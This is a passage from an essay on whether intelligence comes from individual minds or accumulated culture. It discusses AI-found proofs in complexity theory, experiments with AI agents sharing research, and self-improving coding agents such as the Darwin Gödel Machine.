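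The novelty of the ideas is harder to judge. Anthropic's paper cites 92 earlier works, including the 1971 paper in which Stephen Cook introduced this kind of hardness, a conference paper from 2026, and several works on octonions, an eight-dimensional relative of the complex numbers. The algorithm may therefore be a new combination of old parts, like most of the patents that Youn and colleagues studied. Bill Gasarch, who writes *Computational Complexity* with Fortnow, jokingly suggested in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that most mathematicians, like AI, merely combine known ideas and write them up badly.

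The simpler proofs that followed could support either side. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted one within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, described another a month later. (This is John D. Cook, a consultant, not Stephen Cook.) If the refutation has a fairly simple proof, people might have been close to finding it. But no one found it in 27 years, and proofs usually become simpler once mathematicians know the result is true.

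In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow still predicted that settling whether P equals NP would take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. P equals NP if every problem whose solutions are easy to check can also be solved efficiently. He also admitted that in 2022 he had failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years, and he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

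None of this shows what a mind could do without a culture to learn from. The models were trained on far more mathematics than any person could read, so their success fits both the view that ability comes from accumulated knowledge and the view that it comes from a powerful general learner. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) raised a similar question about a solution that OpenAI's agents reached in 88 hours, since human researchers had done preparatory work for it.

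Machines make it possible to separate general intelligence from trial and error spread across many people, because developers decide what a model learns from. Demis Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew around 1911 and seeing whether it can come up with general relativity. Success would show that someone with the physics of the time could have worked out the theory without Einstein's exceptional luck. Researchers could also leave out one branch of mathematics at a time and count how many more tries the model needs, which would measure how much each branch contributes. Nobody can do this with people.

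### Whether AI agents build on each other's work

In January 2025, Byrnes wrote that publicly available AI models lacked the full cycle of generating possibilities, selecting the better ones and accumulating the results. FunSearch had already run such a cycle, but only on problems for which a person had written an evaluator, and its language model learned nothing from the search. A model that works on a proof for 14 million tokens without human input does much more of the generating and selecting itself. It is less clear how well AI systems accumulate knowledge from one task to the next.

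Samuel Schmidgall and Michael Moor tested this in 2025 with AgentRxiv, a shared archive where AI agents could publish and read research reports. The agents looked for better ways to prompt a small language model on a set of mathematics problems, of which it initially solved about 70%. Agents that could read earlier reports raised this to about 78%, while those without access stopped improving at about 74%. Three groups of agents working in parallel with a shared archive reached almost 80%.

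The agents benefited from earlier work, but an improvement of eight percentage points is small compared with what human culture has accumulated. The three groups also did more work in total than one group, so the extra percentage point or two doesn't show that sharing made them cleverer. Derex and colleagues found the same problem with transmission chains, where a lone learner given equal time may do just as well.

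In 2024 Eleni Nisioti and colleagues gave groups of language models a game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Groups whose members changed partners over time did better than groups whose members always saw everyone's results. Derex and Boyd found the same pattern in people. The players in the 2024 study were all copies of the same model, yet the result suggests that too much contact reduces variety among machines too.

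Not every population of agents improves. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had language models play a game of giving and receiving over ten generations. New players could see the strategies of the most successful earlier ones. Players based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became steadily more generous, which made everyone better off, but those based on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. These models are now old, but the experiment shows that the same rules for copying can produce progress or fail to, depending on which model generates the strategies.

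Agents can also be bad at remembering failures. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* found that runs kept redoing work they had already discarded, and proposed showing the model what earlier versions had deleted. An evolutionary program that stores only its successes can try the same bad change repeatedly. In this respect it is closer to mutation than to a human craftsman, who may remember for years that a certain kind of wood splits.

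Another question is whether people can learn from the machines. OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Brinkmann and colleagues had found that a machine's strategy lasts in human culture only if people can learn it. For the refutation, short explanations like O'Donnell's may matter more than the original papers.

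### What hangs on the answer for AI

Wentworth argued in 2024 that even if transmission was the bottleneck for people, AI can avoid it because software is easy to copy. Training a physician takes years, but a company can copy a trained model in minutes and run thousands of copies at once. If each copy has some general intelligence, all of them can use what one has learned.

In Henrich's model of skills in Tasmania, small populations lose skills because they have too few learners to make up for flawed copies. If machines can copy skills without loss, a file on one machine could preserve a skill that would otherwise take 4,500 people to sustain.

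Perfect copies of an AI model don't vary, so its skills never improve through lucky copying errors. The copies will also tend to have the same blind spots, and a thousand of them may explore much less than a thousand people with different experiences. Developers can add variety by giving copies different information or making their outputs more random. The gain from making many copies therefore depends on how good and how varied their new ideas are.

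Pearson doubted that a system could improve its own generality without understanding what that generality consists of. Human history is some evidence against this, since evolution improved brains without understanding anything and people have improved tools they only partly understood. In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues showed something similar in software with a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. It started with a coding agent, a language model plus a program that let it read and edit files. The agent rewrote that program, and the system tested each new version on real software problems and kept an archive of the versions that worked. Over 80 rounds, the share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%.

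Progress was slower when the system discarded the archive and always built on the latest version, and also when the agent doing the rewriting stayed the same. So improvements to the agent helped it make further improvements, even though the system had no theory of what makes a good coding agent. But the underlying language model never changed, and coding is only one kind of problem.

The experiment also needed a test that could show which versions were better. Pearson's doubt is more persuasive as a point about testing than about understanding. A developer can measure coding ability within hours, but any test of generality contains only the kinds of problem its designers thought of. Selecting versions with such a test might produce a system that is good at those problems but no better than before at new ones.

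Other writers argue that forecasts about AI don't depend on which account of human success is true. Developers can build better models if ability comes mostly from individual minds, or run more copies and connect them well if it comes mostly from large populations that share what they learn. Either way, they argue, AI could become far more capable, and people can measure its progress directly instead of inferring it from human prehistory. Pope's account of human evolution implies slower change than some forecasts do, but only because he thinks AI already learns from accumulated culture and so won't make a sudden gain by starting to.

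That argument is right about the broad direction, particularly after the results of 2026, but the two accounts still differ about what would limit AI. If good ideas are the main constraint, a better model should speed up progress in nearly every field. If progress mostly comes from trying things and keeping what works, its speed will depend on how quickly people or machines can run tests. A computer can check a proof without waiting for anything in the outside world, but a drug trial may take years to show whether patients live longer, and running more copies of a model won't shorten that wait.
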